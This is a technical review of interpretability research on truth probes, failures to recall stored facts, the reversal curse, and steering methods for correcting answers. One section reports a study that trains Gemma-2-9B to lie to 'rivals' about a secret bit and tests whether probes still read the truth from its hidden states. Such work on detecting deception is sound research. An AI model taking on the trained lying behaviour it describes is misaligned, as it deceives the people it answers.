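| Method | Associated, Llama | Unassociated, Llama | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at last token of prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
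| Probe at subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Page views, which come from outside the model, detected Llama's unassociated errors almost as well as the best probe did. A probe with an AUROC of 0.93 may therefore work largely by detecting how familiar the subject is. For associated errors, familiarity no longer helped and the probes did much worse.

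A follow-up experiment found the same pattern in Llama's behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned the model to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors while still answering those it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those with unassociated errors but only 28% of those with associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had originally answered correctly. When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of new questions with such errors.

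Two things weaken the conclusion that hidden states reflect recall rather than truth. The best probe reached 0.69 on Llama's associated errors, where both simple predictors were at chance, so the hidden states contained some information about correctness that familiarity doesn't explain. The way the two kinds of error are defined also makes the result more likely. An unassociated error is one in which the subject's name influenced the output less than it does on average in correct answers, so we would expect its hidden states to look different. The researchers acknowledge this for the attention measurements, but they found the same contrast when they disturbed other parts of the computation.

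Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but 29% of its errors about the most viewed subjects. A probe that misses these errors would be least reliable on the topics people probably ask about most.

### Testing on sentences the model wrote

Azaria and Mitchell's false statements were often absurd, such as the claim that zebras fly. A model would rarely write such a statement, so a probe's success on them is weak evidence that it can detect the errors models make in practice. Servedio and colleagues replaced the random falsehoods with ones to which the model assigned about the same probability as the truth, and dropped facts that the model seemed not to know. The best average probe accuracy for Llama 2-7B fell only moderately, from 83% to 77%.

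Next they tested the probe on sentences the model itself had written. They asked the model each question from a trivia dataset ten times and kept the questions it got right about half the time, which gave them true and false answers to the same questions. GPT-4o mini graded the answers. Even when they trained the probe on such sentences, its average accuracy was at most 59% for Llama and 58% for OPT-6.7B, an older model. Choosing a better threshold didn't help.

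Servedio and colleagues kept these questions because they took a mixture of right and wrong answers as a sign that the model knew something about the fact. But a model that has narrowed the answer to two names and picks one at random will also be right half the time, and a probe may then have no further knowledge to find. The test leaves out questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which would be easier for a probe that detects familiarity.

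The probe's position may also explain part of the drop. Servedio and colleagues followed Azaria and Mitchell in using the last token of the sentence, and discarded answers shorter than five tokens. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe at the end of the exact answer worked much better than one at the end of the whole response. So this experiment is good evidence that Azaria and Mitchell's method doesn't work well on realistic text, but weaker evidence that the hidden states contain nothing useful.

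### The true answer and the expected answer

In most training data for truth probes, the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, devised a game in which these two answers can differ. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and somebody asks the model for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

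| Person asking | Secret bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

If the training data contain only allies, a probe for the secret bit and a probe for the expected answer have identical labels, so they are the same probe. With rivals, the labels are opposites. Every pair of examples that the probe ranks correctly by one label is a pair that it ranks incorrectly by the other, and therefore

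AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the secret bit

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it always gave rivals a false answer about a secret bit. To keep probes from relying on the output symbol, each prompt assigned the bit's two values to a random pair of letters, and the model answered with a letter. A probe trained on prompts with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit when the model was talking to rivals. A probe trained on prompts with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the bit could still be decoded from them.

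This second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled examples of deception, which would be hard to obtain for a model that nobody has caught deceiving. The comparison shows that the bit was still readable, but because the training data also differed, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

Probes trained on examples with allies don't always track the expected answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the secret bit, yet such probes still scored 0.82 and 0.97 for the secret bit in these models. A high score on new examples with allies doesn't show whether a probe will track the secret bit or the expected answer with rivals. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes that differed only in the wording of their training prompt were both perfect on new examples with allies, but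 scored 0.08 and 0.99 on the same examples with rivals.

If the prompt states the secret bit, a probe may only be detecting a copy of the input, which is very different from detecting a fact stored in the weights. Jayabahu partly addressed this problem with a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In that version, a probe trained on both allies and rivals was at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 in later layers. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could detect it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe in later layers was detecting something the model had computed. But none of the models deceived reliably in this version, so it doesn't reproduce the main result.

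The training data for the probe in *Inside-Out* had a similar ambiguity. The correct answers were also the model's own answers, so the probe could have learned to detect which answers the model preferred rather than which were correct. But the probe's rankings differed too much from the model's probabilities for it to have followed the model's preference alone.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

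Even a direction that passes a test like Jayabahu's may change its meaning with the context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. When they then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers, the probe scored non-factual answers higher than factual ones.

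This could be Jayabahu's problem again, with the probe following the expected answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore included opposite-day prompts in the training data, with labels based on the facts, and used the new probe in longer conversations. They measured the separation with a margin:

margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)]

The margin is a sum over questions. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the other answer scores −1, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores switch places, it adds −3.

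Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them, using text that a different model had produced. In one, the model was made to talk about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describe itself as a god. In the other, it discussed its own consciousness. By the end, the margins for questions on the conversation's topic had become negative, while those for general questions stayed roughly the same. Repeating the consciousness conversation with Gemma's own replies had a similar effect. Contrast-consistent search also usually did worse than chance on the questions about the topic.

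The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The probe may therefore have been detecting which answer fitted the conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth as Gemma took each side. After a story that was plainly science fiction, the scores changed much less. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and that its knowledge had not changed.

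Sturgeon and colleagues, by contrast, found that prompts asking a model to play historical figures barely changed how its hidden states represented the characters' false beliefs. The replayed conversations may have had a larger effect because they contained many turns in which the model had apparently already made the claims, while a role-play prompt only describes a character. The choice of questions may also matter, since "Do you experience qualia?" is much more disputed than whether light travels through an aether. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, saw little change in the 4B version of Gemma 3, and could repeat only the opposite-day test in Qwen3 14B.

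### Correcting the threshold for "yes"

Even a probe that detects knowledge of facts may not show that the knowledge is hidden, because the model's outputs may contain the same information. Villuri and colleagues found an extreme case in Qwen3-0.6B. They asked the model whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid conclusion by one small change, usually a negation. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

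A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for forms of argument that were not in its training data. By the usual reasoning, the model knew which conclusions were valid but failed to state it. Villuri and colleagues then looked at the margin between the logits for the two answers:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

The model answers "YES" whenever the margin m is above 0. All 1,200 margins were positive, but they were generally larger for valid conclusions, and ranking the conclusions by m gave an AUROC of 0.89. For example, if m is 5 for a valid conclusion and 2 for an invalid one, the model answers "YES" to both, although its output ranks them correctly. A threshold of 3 instead of 0 would make both answers right.

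Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold, about 2.9, on 29 of the 30 forms of argument and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each form. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, compared with 90% for the probe. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, worked just as well. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%, mainly by shifting the margins to centre near zero.

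The probe captured some information that the margin did not. Its AUROC was higher than the margin's by 0.08 for the smallest model but by only 0.01 for the 4B and 8B versions. The difference was 0.12 when the 0.6B model had to judge where an ant would end up after two or three moves on a grid. So a probe can sometimes find appreciably more information than the outputs contain.

The model didn't need to know anything about an argument's subject to judge it, because the premises were in the prompt. A probe on the conclusion alone still reached 0.82, so much of the probe's signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. We can't assume that a corrected threshold would recover as much when the model has to judge from memory whether the Volvo B58 is a BMW product.

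But the experiment does show that a model's raw yes-or-no accuracy is a poor baseline. Azaria and Mitchell's early comparison with prompting used the model's uncorrected answers, so a strong preference for one label could account for some of the gap between 83% and 54–56%. Burns and colleagues corrected for such a preference by choosing a threshold that made the two answers equally common. This raised the average accuracy of the outputs from 62.8% to 67.2%, more than half of the way to the 71.2% that contrast-consistent search achieved.

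### Ranking answers to the same question

The main comparison in *Inside-Out* avoids the threshold problem, because it ranks right and wrong answers to the same question. If a model is biased towards "correct" by the same amount c for every answer, then

S(q, a) + c > S(q, b) + c exactly when S(q, a) > S(q, b)

so the bias has no effect on K. The probability score P(True) rises with the margin between "correct" and "incorrect", and moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the margins. Gekhman and colleagues' average gap of 40% can't come from the kind of failure that Villuri and colleagues corrected.

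Ranking answers within a question also partly addresses the objection about familiarity, because all the answers compared concern the same subject. The ranking could still depend on how familiar the answers are or how strongly the model associates them with the subject. For the Volvo B58, the probe ranked "BMW", a strongly associated wrong answer, below "Volvo", but this is only one example.

A bias that differs between answers would not cancel. Suppose the margins for "Volvo" and "BMW" would be 3 and 2 without bias, but the model's inclination to accept familiar names adds 2 to the margin for "BMW". "BMW" then scores 4 and ranks first. A probe trained on labelled answers can learn to correct for such a bias, but P(True) can't because it had no training.

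A fairer competitor would learn from the same labelled answers using only the outputs, for example with a score such as

s = w₁ log P + w₂ log P_norm + w₃ m

where P and P_norm are the ordinary and length-normalised probabilities of the answer and m is the margin between "correct" and "incorrect". This has three weights, while the probe has thousands. It would still count as an external method under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, and if it ranked answers as well as the probe did, the knowledge would not be hidden. Until somebody makes this comparison, *Inside-Out* doesn't show that the outputs lack the information that its probe detected.

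### What a convincing test would include

The simplest alternative to a probe uses only the text of the answer. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions in their own words, ten features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than a probe on a 4B model (0.95–0.97 against 0.82–0.84). The models' wrong answers were often fragments, so readers could see that they were wrong. Studies of hidden knowledge should therefore report how well both the answer's text and output scores with a corrected threshold predict correctness.

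The test should also include relations the probe was not trained on. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same four relations, using different questions. The probe could have learned what real record label names tend to look like, which would help it rank answers about any musician. Training on three relations and testing on the fourth would rule this out. For the same reason, the test should include associated errors, negated statements and prompts in which the expected answer is false.

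Shuffling the labels shows how high a probe can score by luck. Researchers often test every layer and report the best one, and the best of 29 layers will look good even if none contains anything useful. Vicidomini measured this effect by randomly swapping the labels "true" and "false" within 45 pairs of statements and repeating the whole search 200 times. With these shuffled labels, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.59 and exceeded 0.66 in 5% of runs. The direction fitted to the correct labels scored 0.94, which luck can't explain, but a score of 0.62 on a dataset of this size would have meant little.

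None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe detects. Testing that requires changing the hidden states and checking whether the answers change. Jayabahu trained a probe on both allies and rivals, and it could read the secret bit perfectly. But pushing Gemma's hidden states along the probe's direction made the model tell rivals the truth in at most 2 of 1,000 answers.

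## Why can a stored fact fail to be recalled?

A probe can only find a fact if the question makes the model represent that fact in its hidden states. If the fact is stored in the weights but the question doesn't trigger its recall, a different prompt may still get the right answer from the same model.

Calderon and colleagues measured how common recall failures are. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and tested 13 models.

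### When a fact counts as encoded

One of the facts is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. In the encoding test, one prompt is the start of the Wikipedia article, up to the words "along with bassist", and the other ends the same passage with a question asking for the bassist's name. The model responds to each prompt eight times without reasoning first. With c correct responses and i incorrect ones, the grade for a prompt q is

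g(q) = c / (c + i)

The model counts as encoding the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two prompts. It counts as knowing the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four of another set of questions, asked without the passage. Two of these have the bassist as the answer and two have the band, and each pair has one formal and one conversational wording. The remaining four of the ten questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

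The test uses only the model's outputs, so it can't show where recall fails. If a model completes the passage but can't answer the questions, the fact may never have reached the hidden states, or it may have reached them but another answer scored higher.

### Five knowledge profiles

Each fact gets one of five profiles for each model. "Thinking" here means writing out some reasoning before answering. The examples are hypothetical.

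| Profile | Example |
|---|---|
| Encoding failure | The model can't name Paterson even with the passage, and thinking doesn't help it answer the four questions. |
| Recall failure | It completes the passage with "Bobby Paterson", but can't say which band he formed, with or without thinking. |
| Direct recall | It completes the passage and answers all four questions without thinking. |
| Recall with thinking | It completes the passage but answers all four questions only after writing down what it remembers about Friends Again. |
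| Inference without encoding | It can't complete a passage about the first Oasis gig, but reasons that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that booked new bands. |

The last profile may also include some facts that the model had stored but the two encoding prompts missed.

### Results for 13 models

The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile. It leaves out inference without encoding, which accounted for at most 1.2% of facts in every model except GPT-5 mini (3.2%).

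| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
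| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 28.1 | 14.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode nearly all the facts but fail to recall 26% and 34% directly, respectively. With thinking, they still fail to recall 11% and 12%. OpenAI and Google have since introduced GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, so none of the models in the table is now its developer's flagship, and the study doesn't show whether the newer models have the same problem.

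Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two prompts, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. If a model had a 93% chance of passing each prompt or question, independently of the others, it would encode 1 − 0.07² = 99.5% of the facts and know 0.93⁴ = 75%. These results are close to the figures for Gemini 3 Pro, even though recall in this example is no harder than completing the passage. But GPT-5 passed both of the questions that ask for the object, such as the bassist, for only 83% of the facts it encoded. Those questions have the same answer as the encoding prompts and differ only in leaving out the passage, so there is a real gap, though it is smaller than in the headline figures.

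Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more but don't necessarily recall better, citing the Gemma 3 models. Between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the larger models also had more stored facts that they could fail to recall. As a share of the facts each model encoded, direct recall rose with size, from 6% to 24%, 37% and 47%. Size therefore seems to help with both storage and recall, at least in this family. Among the stronger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 encode almost the same share of facts, and GPT-4.1 recalls slightly more of them directly. GPT-5 does better overall because thinking helps it more.

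### Rare facts and reversed questions

Facts from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages are harder to recall, even when a model has encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% in the first group and 63.3% in the second. Every frontier model in the study showed a similar pattern. Earlier researchers usually attributed errors about obscure subjects to missing knowledge. That is still a good explanation for small models such as Gemma 3 4B, whose encoding rate differed much more between the two groups than the frontier models' rates did.

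Recall also depends on whether a question asks for the subject or the object of a fact. For facts it encoded, GPT-5 answered both questions about the object correctly 82.9% of the time, but both questions about the subject 74% of the time. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on questions about the subject. The difference remained when the researchers included facts that the models did not encode, which suggests that it isn't caused by the encoding test, which also asks for the object.

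The disadvantage of reversed questions disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. Nine models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. However, the models could also answer using only the direction they learned. If the options for "Which band did Bobby Paterson form?" include "Love and Money", a model can go from the band to its bassist and check whether the names match. The result therefore shows that the fact is stored and usable, but not that the model can go from the bassist to the band.

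By contrast, rewording a question had no detectable effect. The researchers ran 104 comparisons between formal and conversational wordings, and none was significant.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the difficulty with reversed questions well known in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts so that its earlier training could not help. Some sentences put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Each kind had 30 facts, and each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order.

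When the training text gave the description before the name, the model supplied the right name for 96.7% of new questions that gave the description, but the right description for only 0.1% of questions that gave the name. When the name came first in training, the model supplied the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 0% of the time. In that last case, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the training data. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

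The training objective makes this less surprising. Training on a sentence that gives the name n and then the description d raises

log P(d | n)

while the reversed question depends on P(n | d). In ordinary probability, Bayes' rule links the two. But a language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, and "Barrington directed the film" and "the film's director was Barrington" are different strings. The model computes a description from the hidden states that follow a name, and a name from those that follow a description. Training on one order need not make the other more likely.

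A knowledge graph doesn't have the reversal curse. In TransE, h + r ≈ t also means h ≈ t − r, so each triple trains both directions. KaLM's contrastive loss also trains both directions, but its text loss only trains the model to write tails. The written tails improved about twice as much as the written heads, which fits the reversal curse, though heads may also be harder to name because many entities can share a tail.

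The experiment with invented facts is more convincing than the test on real people because the researchers controlled everything the model learned about those facts. In the test on real people, GPT-4 named a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one correct reply in ten attempts counted as a success. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its training data put the parent or the child first. Its training on privacy may also have made it reluctant to answer, but Llama models without such training also did much better at naming parents than children.

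The reversal curse applies only to facts stored in a model's weights. If the prompt states that A is B, the model can readily infer that B is A.

Changing the training objective or the training data can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns to fill gaps using the text on both sides, reached about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, but kept chosen strings such as names intact. The sentence about Barrington would become "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". For the same amount of computation, this gave far better results on reversed tasks.

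Golovneva and colleagues also explain why trillions of words of ordinary text don't solve the problem. A few facts appear extremely often and most appear rarely, so many facts are stated in only one order even across the entire internet.

### Facts learned in only one wording

A model can fail to recall a fact even when the question asks for it in the same direction as the training text states it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They described each person in a six-sentence biography, drawing the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and asked the same kinds of question about the other half.

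When the training data contained only one biography of each person, with the sentences always in the same order, the models could memorise the texts but answered almost none of the questions correctly. Longer training, larger models and different fine-tuning settings did not help. Accuracy improved greatly when the training data included several differently worded biographies of each person, biographies with the sentences shuffled, or biographies with the full name in place of "he" or "she".

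Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the hidden states of models that had learned biographies. When the training data included varied biographies of each person, a nearly linear probe could read the person's attributes from the hidden states at their name. When it included only one biography per person, the information was spread across the other words of the text. In the biography of Anya Briar Forger, for example, the major "Communications" always follows her birth date, Princeton and MIT. A model can learn to predict the major from this passage without connecting it to the name alone, but a question about her major contains only the name. This is the most direct evidence from the recall experiments of a failure between weights and hidden states, because the model can reproduce the fact but the probe can't read it from the hidden states at the name.

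Dependence on a particular text may also help explain the results for rare facts. An obscure subject probably has fewer descriptions in the training data, so a model is more likely to tie facts about it to one particular text. Calderon and colleagues supply that text when they test for encoding and remove it when they test for knowledge. The link is only plausible, because page views are an indirect measure of how often and in how many ways people have written about a subject.

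Questions in the original training data also helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model from the start on all the biographies together with questions about half the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, accuracy was 77.7%. Including several varied biographies of some people, called "celebrities" in the paper, also improved answers about people with only one. Web text contains both questions and celebrities, so commercial models trained on it should not fail as completely as the small models did.

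BERT-like models, which learn to predict words from the context on both sides, could not answer most of the questions even after training on varied biographies. The exceptions were questions whose answer was a single word or several independent words, such as a day, month and year. The gap-filling objective that helped GLM with reversed questions therefore does not always fix poor recall.

### Different parameters for the same fact

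A model may also be able to use a fact in one type of task but not another. Elhelo and colleagues studied this with 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. They put each fact into six formats: an ordinary sentence to complete, a sentence with a gap, an open question, a multiple-choice question, a question asking for the wrong option, and a statement to judge true or false.

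Their test of whether all formats use one store, described earlier, depends on when each fact and each format first becomes available during training. Writing E for that checkpoint, the prediction is

E(fact in format) ≤ max(E(fact in any other format), E(format))

Suppose a model first names Paris as the capital of France in an open question at checkpoint 10 and can handle multiple choice by checkpoint 20. It should also pick Paris in the multiple-choice version by then. OLMo-3-7B did not meet this expectation in nearly half of all cases, and the problem persisted in a version with 32 billion parameters (50.3%).

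Facts that first appeared in a format where the model had to produce the answer were usually more likely to appear in other formats too. Excluding true-or-false statements, they appeared on time in other formats at rates of 40–90%, compared with 3–42% for facts that first appeared in a format where the model chose between options. This is unsurprising, since choosing Paris from four cities requires less knowledge than naming it.

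In the removal experiments, the researchers found the components for each fact and format by training a mask that selects attention heads and MLP neurons. The selected components had to be both necessary for the answer and sufficient to restore it. To test sufficiency, they replaced the subject in the prompt, such as "France", with meaningless letters and inserted the selected components' activity from a run on the original prompt. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, this recovered 69–102% of the lost accuracy in the intended format and little in the others.

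These results are hard to reconcile with a single store that the model reads differently for each format. Removing part of that store should have affected the fact in every format, and removing the components that read it for one format should have affected every fact in that format. But the training penalised masks that disturbed other formats, so it would have avoided selecting any components that the formats share. The experiment shows that separate components exist, but shared ones may exist too. It also covered only well-known facts that the models could already give in every format. For a less familiar fact, a model may have learned components for some formats and not for others, and it would then fail to recall the fact when asked in a format it lacks components for.

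### Why reasoning before the answer helps

Reasoning improves recall considerably, even on questions with no intermediate steps, such as "Who is the author of this book?" It helps most where recall without it is weakest. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts rose by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. For GPT-5, thinking added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

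In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why recall fails, using three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They tested the models on SimpleQA Verified and the four relations from *Inside-Out*, and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Reasoning increased pass@k for every model, often by more at large k, and almost doubled it in one case. Reasoning therefore produced correct answers that the models would hardly ever have given without it. These are much like the answers in *Inside-Out* that the probe ranked first even though they did not appear in 1,000 samples. Reasoning did not help more on questions labelled as requiring several steps than on simple ones.

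Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other questions. Each added token gives the model another set of hidden states for computing information that later tokens can use. Writing the phrase only once worked less well, so the improvement didn't come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode. More filler helped only up to a point, and results on SimpleQA Verified declined once the input exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

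The content of the reasoning also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k and worked much better than filler of similar length. They call the effect factual priming, by analogy with human memory, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall. For example, without reasoning the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal, but it correctly answered Birendra after receiving facts about the earlier kings. A list of the first nine kings also lets the model count to the tenth, so this example isn't purely one of priming.

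The two mechanisms seem to matter in different ways. Ordinary reasoning gave single-answer accuracies of 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions, so filler alone produced most of that improvement. The facts helped more when the model had many attempts.

Elhelo and colleagues found a third possible mechanism: reasoning lets a model use the components for other formats. For instance, a model that reasons about a multiple-choice question may write "The Kharga Oasis is in Egypt" and then pick the matching option, which uses what it learned for completing sentences. In Gemma-2-9B, they removed the components for one format and asked the model in that format which country a landmark is in. Accuracy fell by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. When they instead removed the components for whichever other format did the most damage, direct answers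 lost at most 8%, while answers after reasoning lost 11–31%. Reasoning involves more steps, and so more places for damage to take effect, which could explain the second result but wouldn't explain why removing the format's own components did less harm.

Reasoning can also introduce mistakes. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each reasoning text against the web. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared texts about the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its rate without them and fitted a line with a slope of 0.84, where 1 would mean no effect. But some of these rates came from as few as ten texts, and noise in the rates without false facts would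 lower the slope even if false facts did no harm. Choosing only reasoning with true facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, though a system that can check those facts on the web could also look up the answer.

Whether reasoning helps a model recall facts seems to depend on its training. Asking the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step made them more likely to be right at least once in several attempts, but less likely to be right consistently. Models trained to reason improved on both measures. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, even such models don't reason about factual questions as well as they can. Telling them to think step by step helped them recall facts, though they don't need this instruction for mathematics, and reinforcement learning could teach them to recall more.

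### Recalling a fact or working it out

A model that answers correctly after reasoning may not have stored the fact. It might have inferred from other facts about Manchester that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, or sampled more varied answers and produced the right one by chance. Inference could explain why the trained reasoning models became more consistent, but greater variety can't.

To test whether thinking helps by recall or by inference, Calderon and colleagues compared facts that a model encoded with facts that it didn't. Thinking should help with both if it works by inference, but mainly with encoded facts if it works by recall. Thinking recovered 64% of the facts that GPT-5 encoded but couldn't recall directly (21.5 out of 33.7 percentage points), compared with 17% of those it didn't encode (0.8 out of 4.8). The other models with built-in reasoning showed a similar contrast.

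This is evidence for recall, but the two groups of facts may differ in other ways. A model that has never learned a fact about an obscure band has probably learned little else about the band, so it has less to reason from. The second group is also small, with about 100 facts for GPT-5 and 40 for Gemini 3 Pro.

The filler experiment provides better evidence in individual cases. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 2019 as the year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. After many repetitions of "Let me think.", it gave the correct year, 2018. The filler contained no facts to reason from, and the model probably could not have deduced the year from other facts it knew. It could still have guessed correctly between two recent years, but the average gains across 2,000 questions are too large to be luck.

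## Can the answer be corrected when the hidden state carries the right one?

Reasoning before answering can bring a stored fact into a model's hidden states. But a model sometimes gives a wrong answer even when a probe can already read the right one from those states. Using a probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers helped only a little, and moving the threshold for "yes" helps only with yes-or-no judgments. A more direct approach, called steering, changes the hidden states while the model runs.

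### Early attempts

Kenneth Li and colleagues proposed a method called inference-time intervention in 2023. They trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads to separate true answers from false ones, and picked the heads whose probes did best. While the model wrote, they pushed each of these outputs in the direction of truth:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here x is the output of a head, θ is the direction (a vector of length 1), σ measures how much the head's outputs usually vary along θ, and α sets the strength of the push. The push is the same for every question, whatever the model was about to answer.

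Decoding by contrasting layers, or DoLa, leaves the hidden states alone and changes how the model chooses a token. Chuang and colleagues, who introduced it, assumed that later layers add much of the factual information, so that a token which gains probability late is more likely to be right. They apply the unembedding matrix to an earlier layer as well as to the last one, and score each token by

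log p_last(token) − log p_early(token)

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington state. At an earlier layer, Seattle has a probability of 0.4 and Olympia 0.05. At the last layer, Seattle has 0.5 and Olympia 0.3. The scores are 0.22 for Seattle and 1.79 for Olympia, so the method changes the answer from Seattle to Olympia. It normally ignores tokens with a very low probability at the last layer, because a token that rose from a millionth to a thousandth would otherwise get the highest score. Lv and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the assumption, since the final layer lowered the score of the correct answer in every model they examined.

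Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) tested both approaches in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, and neither did well. Adding a fixed direction to the hidden states, based on Li and colleagues' method, never changed a model's accuracy by more than 0.8 percentage points on three sets of two-choice questions. This may not be a fair test of the original idea, in which the direction was supposed to represent truth. If a probe has instead learned whether the first or the second option is right, adding its direction to every state favours the same option every time.

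In a later version of the paper, DoLa did not improve accuracy on TruthfulQA for any of five models. The models only had to give the label of an option, so these tests provide little evidence about DoLa's effect on longer answers.

### Matching the prediction to the knowledge

Park and colleagues designed their own method, KAPPA, to make a different change for each question. They gave a model questions with two options, saved the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and trained two linear probes on it. The knowledge probe predicts which option is correct, and the prediction probe predicts which option the model will choose. For a hidden state h, the two readings are

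k = u_know · h + b_know

p = u_pred · h + b_pred

where each u holds a probe's weights and each b is a constant. Suppose the question is whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, with positive readings for Canberra and negative ones for Sydney. If k is 2 and p is −2, a probe can read "Canberra" from the state, but the model is about to choose Sydney.

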